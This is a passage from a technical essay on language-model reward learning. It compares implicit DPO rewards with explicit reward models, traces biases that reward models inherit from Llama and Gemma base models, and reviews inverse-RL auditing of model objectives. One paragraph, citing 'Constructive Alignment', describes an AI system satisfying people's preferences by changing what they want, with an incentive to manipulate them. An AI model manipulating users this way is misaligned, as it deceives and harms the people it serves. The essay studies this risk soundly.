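where 1[a = b] is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. Suppose that both contexts give "yes" a probability of 0.4 and "certainly" 0.3, and spread the rest thinly over many other tokens, so that the last term is about 0.25. If both tokens are "yes", ρ is 1 − 0.8 + 0.25 = 0.45. If one is "yes" and the other is "certainly", ρ is −0.7 + 0.25 = −0.45. So rewarding "yes" can lower the reward of "certainly". This happens because next-token probabilities sum to one, and extra probability for one word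 has to come from the others that could have stood in its place, including its synonyms.

Razin and colleagues prove an extreme case of this for one-token responses, again with fixed representations. However long training lasts, the implicit reward gives the same score to any two tokens that never appeared in the comparisons, so its accuracy on them is 50%. An explicit reward can rank them correctly if the base model's representations separate good answers from bad ones.

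They then tested the prediction without holding the representations fixed. They trained four small language models, once as explicit reward models and once as implicit ones, to prefer agreement with a statement ("A truthful reply is yes") to disagreement ("My judgement: no"). Both ranked the original responses perfectly. On reworded responses, such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit models were still perfect, while the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time.

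A score of 2% is far worse than guessing, and the wording may be partly responsible. Both of the reworded agreeing responses begin with "My", and so did two of the four disagreeing responses used in training. A policy that had learned not to begin with "My" would rank the reworded pairs backwards. It would still be relying on particular tokens, as the theory predicts, but a different paraphrase might have given a less extreme result.

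The larger experiments used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, Razin and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, a collection of ranked chat responses, and had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test responses or translate them into French and Spanish. In the other, they trained on RewardMATH, which contains right and wrong solutions to math problems. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each kind of reward ranked correctly.

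| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same dataset | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | Paraphrased and translated chat | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | Same dataset | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The fifth row is the clearest case, because the subject stayed the same while the text changed, and the implicit reward's accuracy fell almost to chance. After training on chat, though, the implicit reward was ten points more accurate than the explicit one on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues leave the reason to future work. Their result for familiar chat data also differs from that of Lin and colleagues, who found no gap there.

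The gap remained when Razin and colleagues trained implicit rewards using only the policy's own log-probability, with no reference term. The reference policy therefore does not cause these failures, although it is the obvious difference between the two formulas. They come from storing the reward in the probabilities of particular tokens, which fits the view of the implicit reward as a description of a policy.

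The result also limits how much Theorem 1 of Rafailov and colleagues supports the first reading. A policy that expresses the reward exists, but training on a finite set of comparisons may not find it, and here it did not.

The explicit model's success doesn't prove independence from its base model either. It could score "certainly" correctly because the base model already represented that word much like "yes", which is a case where dependence by learning helped.

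A more recent benchmark supports the same conclusion, but with weaker controls. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) contains 1,097 sets of four responses that differ in style, such as in formality or length, and prompts that each make one of the four the best fit. It compares an explicit reward model with a DPO model, both derived from Tulu 3 8B. The explicit model chose correctly in 62.7% of pairs and the DPO model's log-ratio in 55.4%, where guessing would give 50%. For picking the best of all four responses, the figures were 39.3% and 31.1%, where guessing would give 25%.

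A reward that favors particular words in general would not judge style well on these prompts, which require matching the style to what the user asked for. Language models wrote all the responses and the tailored prompts, and Zhou and Li used released models rather than training both under identical conditions, so the comparison is weaker evidence about the cause than the experiments of Razin and colleagues.

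### Ranking right answers without producing them

Another explanation for the gap is that an implicit reward is harder to learn. It is computed from a policy, which might have to learn to write good responses to recognise them, whereas an explicit reward model only has to recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is generally hard.

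They trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on 1,000 networks of ten points, each with one valid route and one invalid one. On 200 new networks, the implicit reward identified the valid route 99.3% of the time and the explicit reward 98.0%. They then had the implicit model's policy generate one route for each of the 1,200 networks, and none of the routes were valid.

Their Theorem 1 (a different theorem from Rafailov and colleagues') explains how this is possible. Let C(x) be the set of correct responses to a prompt. A log-ratio can score every correct response at least δ above every incorrect one even if

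π(C(x)|x) ≤ π_ref(C(x)|x) exp(δ/β).

The proof uses the best policy for a reward that is δ for correct responses and 0 for incorrect ones. This policy makes each correct response more likely by at most a factor of exp(δ/β). For example, if δ is ln 2, β is 1, and the reference answers correctly one time in a million, the new policy answers correctly about two times in a million, even though its log-ratio ranks every pair correctly.

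In a network of ten points with only one cycle, 20 of the 3,628,800 possible orderings trace it, because the route can start anywhere and run in either direction. A policy that chose orderings at random would succeed about once in 181,000 attempts, so training could make the valid orderings many times more likely and still produce no success in 1,200 samples. The theorem allows this outcome but doesn't guarantee it, because with β at 0.01, as in the experiment, even a margin of 0.1 would allow the probability of a correct answer to rise by a factor of about 22,000.

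This strongly supports the second reading. The log-ratio contained nearly perfect information about which routes were valid, but the policy's behaviour showed none of it, because the information was in how probabilities had changed. Accurate ranking is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour, as with the policy trained from the second reference in the three-response example.

### "Love" and "freedom"

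The experiments so far compare two kinds of reward built from the same base model. Testing the first reading directly requires changing the base model while keeping the kind of reward fixed.

The idea for such a test came from Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They had reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This exhaustive token search is feasible because a vocabulary has only about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Gemma, and it is certain to find the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers. One developer had used the same preference data to train two reward models, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma version gave its highest scores mostly to variants of "love", while the Llama version put "freedom" first.

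Across ten leading reward models, the base model alone explained about a quarter of the variation in how similarly two models ranked the tokens, but this evidence is suggestive at best. When the analysis also included developer, size and position on the RewardBench leaderboard, leaderboard position accounted for most of the similarity, and the base model's effect was only marginally significant. These factors are hard to separate with ten models, because the top three were all based on Gemma and the next six on Llama.

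In the 2026 follow-up study, Christian and colleagues again used ten leading models, six based on Llama and four on Gemma, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They replaced the single question with 54 variants, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. They scored words from two dictionaries compiled by psychologists, rather than whole vocabularies. One covers agency, meaning individual goals and achievement ("success", "skills"), and communion, meaning relationships with others ("friends", "love").

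For the question about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. For the question about the worst thing, both differences reversed. The reversal rules out the simplest explanation, that one family's models give higher scores to certain words whatever the question. Results from a second dictionary, of moral terms, were less consistent. Gemma-based models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher for both questions, which looks more like a general preference for the words than a judgement about them.

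The difference in agency and communion had an effect size of 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, which Christian and colleagues call medium. If the rankings followed a normal distribution, two groups that far apart would overlap by about 84%. The Llama-based models did not prefer agency overall. On average, their ten highest-scoring tokens included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, while those of the Gemma-based models included five communion words and no agency words.

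### Tracing the difference to the base models

If the reward models inherited this difference, it should already exist in the language models they came from, and Christian and colleagues found it there. Llama 3.2 3B gave relatively more probability to agency words and Gemma 2 2B to communion words, and the pattern again reversed for the worst thing. Both models showed the same difference before any instruction tuning, so it goes back to pretraining.

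They also treated the difference between the two families as a reward, using the general formula for any pair of models. The raw log-ratio, log(π_Llama/π_Gemma), was not very useful because its most extreme values belonged to junk tokens that neither model would write, so they multiplied it by the average of the two models' probabilities. On this score, "Freedom" ranked first among more than 85,000 shared tokens, and "Love" ranked second to last, ahead only of a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size.

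The weighting makes the score easier to read, but the result is no longer the reward in the formula. In the three-response example, B and C have the same log-ratio of −0.470, but weighting by the average of the reference and trained probabilities gives B a score of −0.152 and C a score of −0.0004. The weighted score highlights the largest visible changes in behaviour, and it would miss a difference between two models on a harmful response that both rarely write.

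A simple model shows why the log-ratio between the families might match the difference between explicit reward models. Suppose an explicit model's score is

r(x, y) + c log π_b(y|x),

where r is what the comparisons support, π_b is the model's own base and c is a small positive number. Two reward models trained on the same comparisons, one from each family, would then differ by c log(π_Llama/π_Gemma). This is the implicit reward between the families, with c in place of β. Nobody has measured c, and real inheritance is probably less tidy.

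Some independent evidence supports a term of this kind. In 2025, Christian and colleagues found that reward models tend to give higher scores to more common words. After they controlled for how positive each word was, the tendency remained in two of ten models for the "best thing", five for the "greatest" and eight for the "worst". They suggest that the base model's word probabilities may be carrying over into the reward.

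Such a leak would change what the KL penalty does. Putting the score above into the formula for the best policy gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) π_b(y|x)^(c/β) exp(r(x, y)/β).

If the policy and the reward model come from the same base, that base now influences the trained policy more than once. With c = β = 1 in the example, C would fall from one response in 1,600 to about one in 880,000, because the original reference rarely produced it. With the second reference from the first reading, which writes C half the time, C would rise from 42% of the trained policy's responses to 60%. If the reward model came from another family, the policy would also pick up some of that family's tendencies. A developer who weakened the KL penalty to escape the base model's influence would strengthen the leaked term as well as the reward.

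### Identical comparisons, different bases

The ten models came from several developers, who used different data and methods. To remove those differences, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same comparisons and settings for both.

In the first run, which used about 77,000 comparisons, the gap in agency and communion was widest at the start. As expected, training raised the Gemma-based model's scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered its scores for communion words such as "neighbors", while raising the Llama-based model's scores for words such as "families". But the gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training and never closed.

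Other runs used between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset. The source of the data made little difference, but the amount mattered, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to mitigate the gap between Llama and Gemma. This is what we would expect from dependence by learning. A defender of the first reading could reasonably reply that it claims only that comparisons determine the reward when there are enough of them, so the inherited bias is an estimation error that more data would correct.

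Two further results weaken that reply. A reward model trained from Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. Its preference did not weaken over the 77,000-comparison run and, if anything, grew. After more than 100,000 comparisons, it still differed from both other models. More data may close this gap, but the experiments do not show that it would.

The other result is that a large gap remained between two reward models that other researchers had trained from Gemma and Llama, even with more than 630,000 comparisons. These models keep their base models' ability to generate text, and a regulariser penalises them for losing it. Christian and colleagues suggest that this may also have preserved the base models' biases. If so, the regulariser keeps a reward model close to its base model, much as a KL penalty keeps a policy close to its reference. The base model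 is then, in effect, the reward model's reference. But no one has trained matching models without the regulariser, so its effect is uncertain.

The controlled runs may overstate how much a reward model inherits from its base model. To save computation, Christian and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additions to them. Updating every weight might have let the reward models move further from their base models.

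### How much one-word answers can show

The one-word format is probably the most serious limit on these findings. Preference datasets mostly contain comparisons of full responses to ordinary requests, which provide little evidence about whether "freedom" is a better one-word answer than "love". A reward model has to extrapolate to score such answers, and its base model should matter most when it does. The gap could be much smaller for the paragraphs that a reward model normally scores.

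There is some evidence that the effect persists in longer answers. In the 2025 study, Christian and colleagues used an automated search to find high-scoring answers of several tokens, and saw the same qualitative patterns as with single tokens. However, the search isn't guaranteed to find the best answer, and strings that maximise a score are not typical text.

Llama and Gemma divide text into tokens differently, so tests that scored single tokens could use only tokens found in both vocabularies. That left 82 nouns for comparing the base models' probabilities. The controlled training runs were judged on a single question, and results on two dimensions of value can't show how many others the base model affects.

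None of these experiments measured what happens to a policy trained against the reward models. Christian and colleagues argue that the highest-scoring words matter most because training pushes a policy towards them, but they did not train any policies. A more direct test would be to train two copies of one reference policy, one against a Llama-based reward model and the other against a Gemma-based reward model that had learned from the same comparisons, and measure how far the resulting policies differed on ordinary prompts.

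## Whether the reward can be read as human values

Two reward models built on different base models could rank every pair of responses identically and still both be wrong about what people value. If labellers tend to pick confident answers over correct ones, both models will learn to give confident answers higher scores. Anyone who treats a learned reward as a statement of human values has to assume that labellers' choices fit the model of choice used in training, that the comparisons cover what matters to labellers, that no relevant value remains in the reference policy, and that the person's use of the reward doesn't depend on the arbitrary parts of the score.

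### How each assumption can fail

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that labellers' mistakes are random, but many human errors are systematic. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. If two-thirds of labellers prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, the fitted reward is ln 2 higher for the wrong answer, and collecting more comparisons makes that estimate more precise without correcting the error.

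Labellers may also answer a narrower question than the one that matters. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) imagine developers asking users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Most say yes, but their answers leave out their views on the legality and morality of copying, so a reward fitted to these answers measures only enjoyment.

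A learned reward can omit a value that the base model already acts on. If a base model always replies in the user's language, both responses in every comparison will be in that language. The comparisons then contain no evidence that people care about this, although most would object to a reply they couldn't read. Training on the resulting reward can still work well, because the base model already behaves this way.

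Bou and colleagues found a similar gap when they inferred a reward for non-toxic text in five rounds, adding data each time. A model trained on the first round's reward avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". They attribute this to a poorly identified reward, and models trained on rewards from later rounds did write fluent text. But the true reward was a toxicity classifier's score, which doesn't measure coherence either. The model trained on that score presumably stayed fluent because the KL penalty kept it near a fluent baseline.

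Comparing implicit rewards across prompts causes a different problem. Suppose the reference policy answers an easy prompt well 99% of the time and a hard one well 1% of the time. On both prompts, a good answer has a training reward of 0.693 and a bad one has 0, with β = 1. After optimal training, the good answer's implicit reward is 0.005 on the easy prompt and 0.683 on the hard one, because the prompt constants differ. A developer who kept only responses with implicit rewards above 0.1 would discard every good answer to the easy prompt.

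Bou and colleagues found that the inferred reward gave better-calibrated probabilities for pairs than for single texts in all four of their tests with Llama models. With the 1-billion-parameter model on toxicity, the average error was 4 percentage points for pairs and 9 for single texts. The single-text scores still separated toxic from non-toxic text fairly well. One reason may be that the reward depended only on the continuation, so it couldn't add a different constant for each prompt. Ignoring the prompt suits toxicity better than helpfulness, since the same text can answer one prompt but not another.

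### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann show how much depends on the assumption about how people choose. They describe an agent by a reward R and a planner p, which is a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality, biases and mistakes. An observer who knows the agent's policy π perfectly can accept any pair for which

p(R) = π.

Every reward belongs to some planner-reward pair compatible with the policy π, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always returns π. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward. Watching the agent in more environments may not help. The results about second experts relied on knowing the planner.

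Armstrong and Mindermann prove this for policies that always take the same action in a given state, but the idea also applies to the three-response example. All four pairs below produce the trained policy, with β = 1 where there is a KL penalty.

| Planner | Reward for A, B and C |
|---|---|
| Maximises reward, with a KL penalty towards the original reference | 0.693, 0, 0 |
| Minimises reward, with the same KL penalty | −0.693, 0, 0 |
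| Maximises reward, with a KL penalty towards the uniform reference | 0.811, −0.290, −6.279 |
| Ignores reward and always returns the trained policy | 0, 0, 0 |

The second row is the negated pair. It describes an agent that dislikes helpful answers and is bad at avoiding them.

Choosing the simplest explanation does not rule out degenerate pairs, such as those with a planner that ignores the reward, or with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Adding a short instruction, "apply p to R", to a program for any pair that fits produces the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. A program for the policy needs only a few more lines to describe a degenerate pair, so the degenerate pairs are about as simple as any pair that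 fits.

The pair of planner and reward that people would find reasonable is probably longer. It has to specify, for instance, why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also has to settle questions about rationality on which cultures and individuals disagree. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this pair is longer, since nobody has formally defined a reasonable pair. They have a firmer argument that simplicity can't distinguish a reward from its opposite, because reversing both the planner and the reward takes very little code.

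The argument assumes a sensible programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right pair had the shortest code, but only if they already knew which pair was right.

### The reference and β belong to the planner

The table includes both the reference and β in its description of the planner. Choosing values for them therefore means making an assumption about the agent that its behaviour can't confirm. The exchange identity from the second reading moves preferences between the reward and one part of the planner. Reversing the signs of both the reward and β produces the negated pair and leaves r/β unchanged.

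For a language model, the assumption about how training turns a reward into a policy often has good support, because the developers wrote the training code and chose the reference policy and β. If training came close to the optimum, the log-ratio gives the training reward up to a constant for each prompt. But a reward learned from people also depends on a second planner, the process that leads from labellers' values to their choices, and the Bradley–Terry model is an assumption about that process. A labeller who had the opposite values and usually picked the response that was worse by those values would make the same choices, so nobody could tell the two labellers apart from the training logs.

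Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the problem is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they are being irrational, and these judgements often agree. People must therefore share some assumptions that don't come from observation alone, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. Even a weak one, such as assuming that labellers usually pick the response they would think better on reflection, would rule out the negated pair, but it would not reveal a specific bias, such as favouring confident answers.

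Evidence from inside the agent can also narrow the possibilities. In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls with a very strong hand. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that she is probably ahead. Or she may want Bob to win and think, based on his confident play, that he holds the only hand that beats hers. These rewards are exact opposites, but an observer who could see her algorithm could tell whether she was estimating the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. This works only if the observer correctly understands what the variables in the algorithm stand for, which is harder with a brain than with a labelled program.

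Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming resource rationality, which treats many apparent biases as sensible uses of limited time and thought. This assumption would provide a reason other than simplicity to favour some planners over others. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered related ideas and thought them extremely difficult to apply. Ortega and Braun's theory shows why, since an observer still needs to know the agent's prior behaviour and how limited its resources are.

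Another proposal, in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), is to learn people's biases together with their rewards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that this still requires some restriction on what the biases can be. If the bias is known, though, mistakes can be informative about the reward. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person would stay away from a hole whatever the rewards nearby, so an observer couldn't tell which reward they preferred. An optimist would take the risk and head for the larger reward, which shows their preference.

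### Whether preferences can stand in for values

Even a perfect model of choice would recover only preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are a poor substitute for values, because people construct their preferences from reasons and from concepts such as honesty or health. A reward can record that people prefer one answer to another without recording why, and a developer would need the reason to know how the preference should extend to new cases.

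They also argue that some options can't be compared, such as a democratic country with a severe risk of poverty and a materially secure one without political freedom. Labellers who can't decide between two answers recommending these options might split evenly, and the Bradley–Terry model would then treat the answers as equally good. Now suppose all the labellers prefer a slightly improved version of one answer to the original, but still split evenly between it and the other answer. The log-odds around the triangle of three answers then don't sum to zero, so by the condition of Wills and colleagues no reward can fit the choices.

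Pooling many people's choices raises the question of whose values the reward represents. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that the usual practice amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points for its place in each voter's ranking. Suppose three labellers in five rank response X above Y and Y above Z, while the other two rank Y above Z and Z above X. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the fitted reward puts Y 0.31 above X, even though a majority ranks X first. Some voting theorists would defend that result, but it reflects a choice about how to combine people's views, and that choice isn't visible in the reward.

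Preferences also change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that interacting with AI systems helps form people's preferences, so a system could satisfy them by changing what people want. In Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, a system that gives even a small probability to the reward people would have after manipulation may also have an incentive to manipulate them, if that reward is much easier to satisfy.

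Developers can answer that training only has to produce a good policy, not a true account of human values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly agree. They treat labellers' choices as evidence about standards such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and argue that training on those choices doesn't recover a "true reward function" in anyone's head. They also accept that a single score is reasonable for narrow tasks in which people readily trade one consideration against another, such as planning a trip or solving mathematics homework.

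This defence works when developers keep the reference policy and judge the trained model by its behaviour. A value missing from the reward then does no harm as long as the base model supplies it. But anyone who uses this defence gives up the claim that the reward describes human values, so they can't cite the reward as evidence of what people want. The defence also fails when developers move the reward to a new base model, as the transfer of the harmful response showed.

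### Inferring a model's objective

The Alignment Auditor, by Bou and colleagues, is one of several attempts to recover a language model's objectives from its outputs. It fits a reward that distinguishes a trained model's text from its baseline's. On toxicity, the reward correctly identified the trained model's continuation in 75% of pairs for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 77% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Even a perfect reward would make mistakes on this test, because the two models often write equally good text. In the three-response example, the true reward would identify the trained model's response only 57.5% of the time, counting ties as half.

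The 1-billion-parameter audit's accuracy on pairs was 76% after one round and 75% after five, even though the range of plausible rewards had narrowed enormously. The range was more useful for flagging outputs affected by irrelevant keywords that the researchers had inserted into some prompts. The reward's uncertainty was higher for an affected output than for an unaffected one about 87% of the time, compared with about 56% for a toxicity classifier's score. These results assume the baseline is the correct reference, as it was in these tests.

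In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) use the same kind of data, with 20,000 pairs for each of several small models. Their method, failure-aware inverse reinforcement learning, gives extra weight to pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or almost equally. They retrained a 360-million-parameter model on the inferred reward. About 6% of its outputs were toxic, compared with about 9% using a reward from standard inverse reinforcement learning and 4% using the true reward.

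The extra constraints provably leave fewer rewards that fit, but the true reward need not be among them. The method treats the trained model's response as the better one in every pair, which is sometimes false. In 15% of pairs in the three-response example, the trained model gives an evasive or harmful response while the reference gives the helpful one. The true reward ranks the helpful response higher in all of these pairs, so the method would treat them as failures and push the reward in the wrong direction.

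The results with a 410-million-parameter model are consistent with this concern. Patel and colleagues measured the distance between the inferred reward and the true reward used in training, after removing differences of level and scale. The distance was 0.71 for a standard method and 0.82 for the failure-aware version without toxicity labels, although their text describes that version as the most accurate on this measure. That version still classified responses best. When labels identified the failures, the distance fell to 0.63. An inferred reward can therefore get better at separating good outputs from bad ones while moving further from the true reward.

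In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) explicitly assume that the trained model is the best policy under a KL penalty towards the baseline. They show a network one response from the trained model among several from the baseline and train it to identify the trained model's response, so the baseline probabilities and the prompt constant cancel. The resulting scores correlated with the true rewards at 0.89 or higher. Correlation doesn't measure scale, which this method can't recover without β. Beigi and colleagues say they need only a reward that explains the change in behaviour, not the exact one from training. This is the second reading, and their evidence supports it.

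Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, start from examples of good responses instead of a trained model. Their method, PARED, describes each response by eight features: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, the proportions of five topics, and length. A simple classifier estimates the probability D that a response came from the examples and not from the policy in training, and the reward is log D. If the classifier were perfect, this would equal

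log [q_E / (q_E + q_π)],

where q_E and q_π are the probabilities of the response's features under the examples and the policy.

The reward therefore uses the current policy as a reference, and the KL penalty uses a second, fixed reference. A trait that the examples and the policy share equally adds nothing to the reward. If the policy matched the examples exactly, every response would get the same reward, ln ½, even though the examples would be as good as before.

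PARED worked well for some models. After a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained to imitate 4,000 example responses, a judge model preferred its answers to the original model's in 79% of decided comparisons. Adding PARED raised this to 86%, while adding DPO raised it to 82%. On a Gemma model, however, training directly on the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores did better than PARED, with 76% against 62%.

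A reward learned relative to one policy can mislead when it is applied to another. Wiliński and colleagues fitted the classifier once and kept it fixed while the Qwen model trained. The classifier had given length a positive weight, and the average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the examples averaged only 532. The win rate fell to 58%. When the researchers kept refitting the classifier to the model's latest responses, the average length stayed near 648 tokens. Someone who read the fixed reward as a statement of human values would conclude that people want ever longer answers, but length had only helped to separate the examples from an earlier policy's responses.

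GPT-5.1 wrote the example responses for the Qwen experiment, following instructions to address either adults or children, although the paper's title refers to "humans". The inferred reward is therefore evidence about how GPT-5.1 behaves under those instructions, and only for traits that affect the eight features.

### The reward with and without its reference

Someone who has only the implicit rewards from the three-response example can infer that training doubled the odds of A against either alternative. If they also know β and have reason to trust both the training and the Bradley–Terry model, they can predict how often labellers would choose A over B. They can't tell how often the model writes C, or whether B and C tie because people are indifferent, because nobody was asked to compare them, or because the base model already avoided C.

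Someone who has the reference policy can calculate the model's behaviour and see that its strong preference for B over C was there before training. The reward may therefore be incomplete for that comparison, which is useful to know before applying it to another base model. For an explicit reward model, knowing the base model gives only a hint about where the reward may be incomplete.

The reference policy still doesn't show whether people care about avoiding C. To find out, someone has to show them B and C and ask which they prefer and why.
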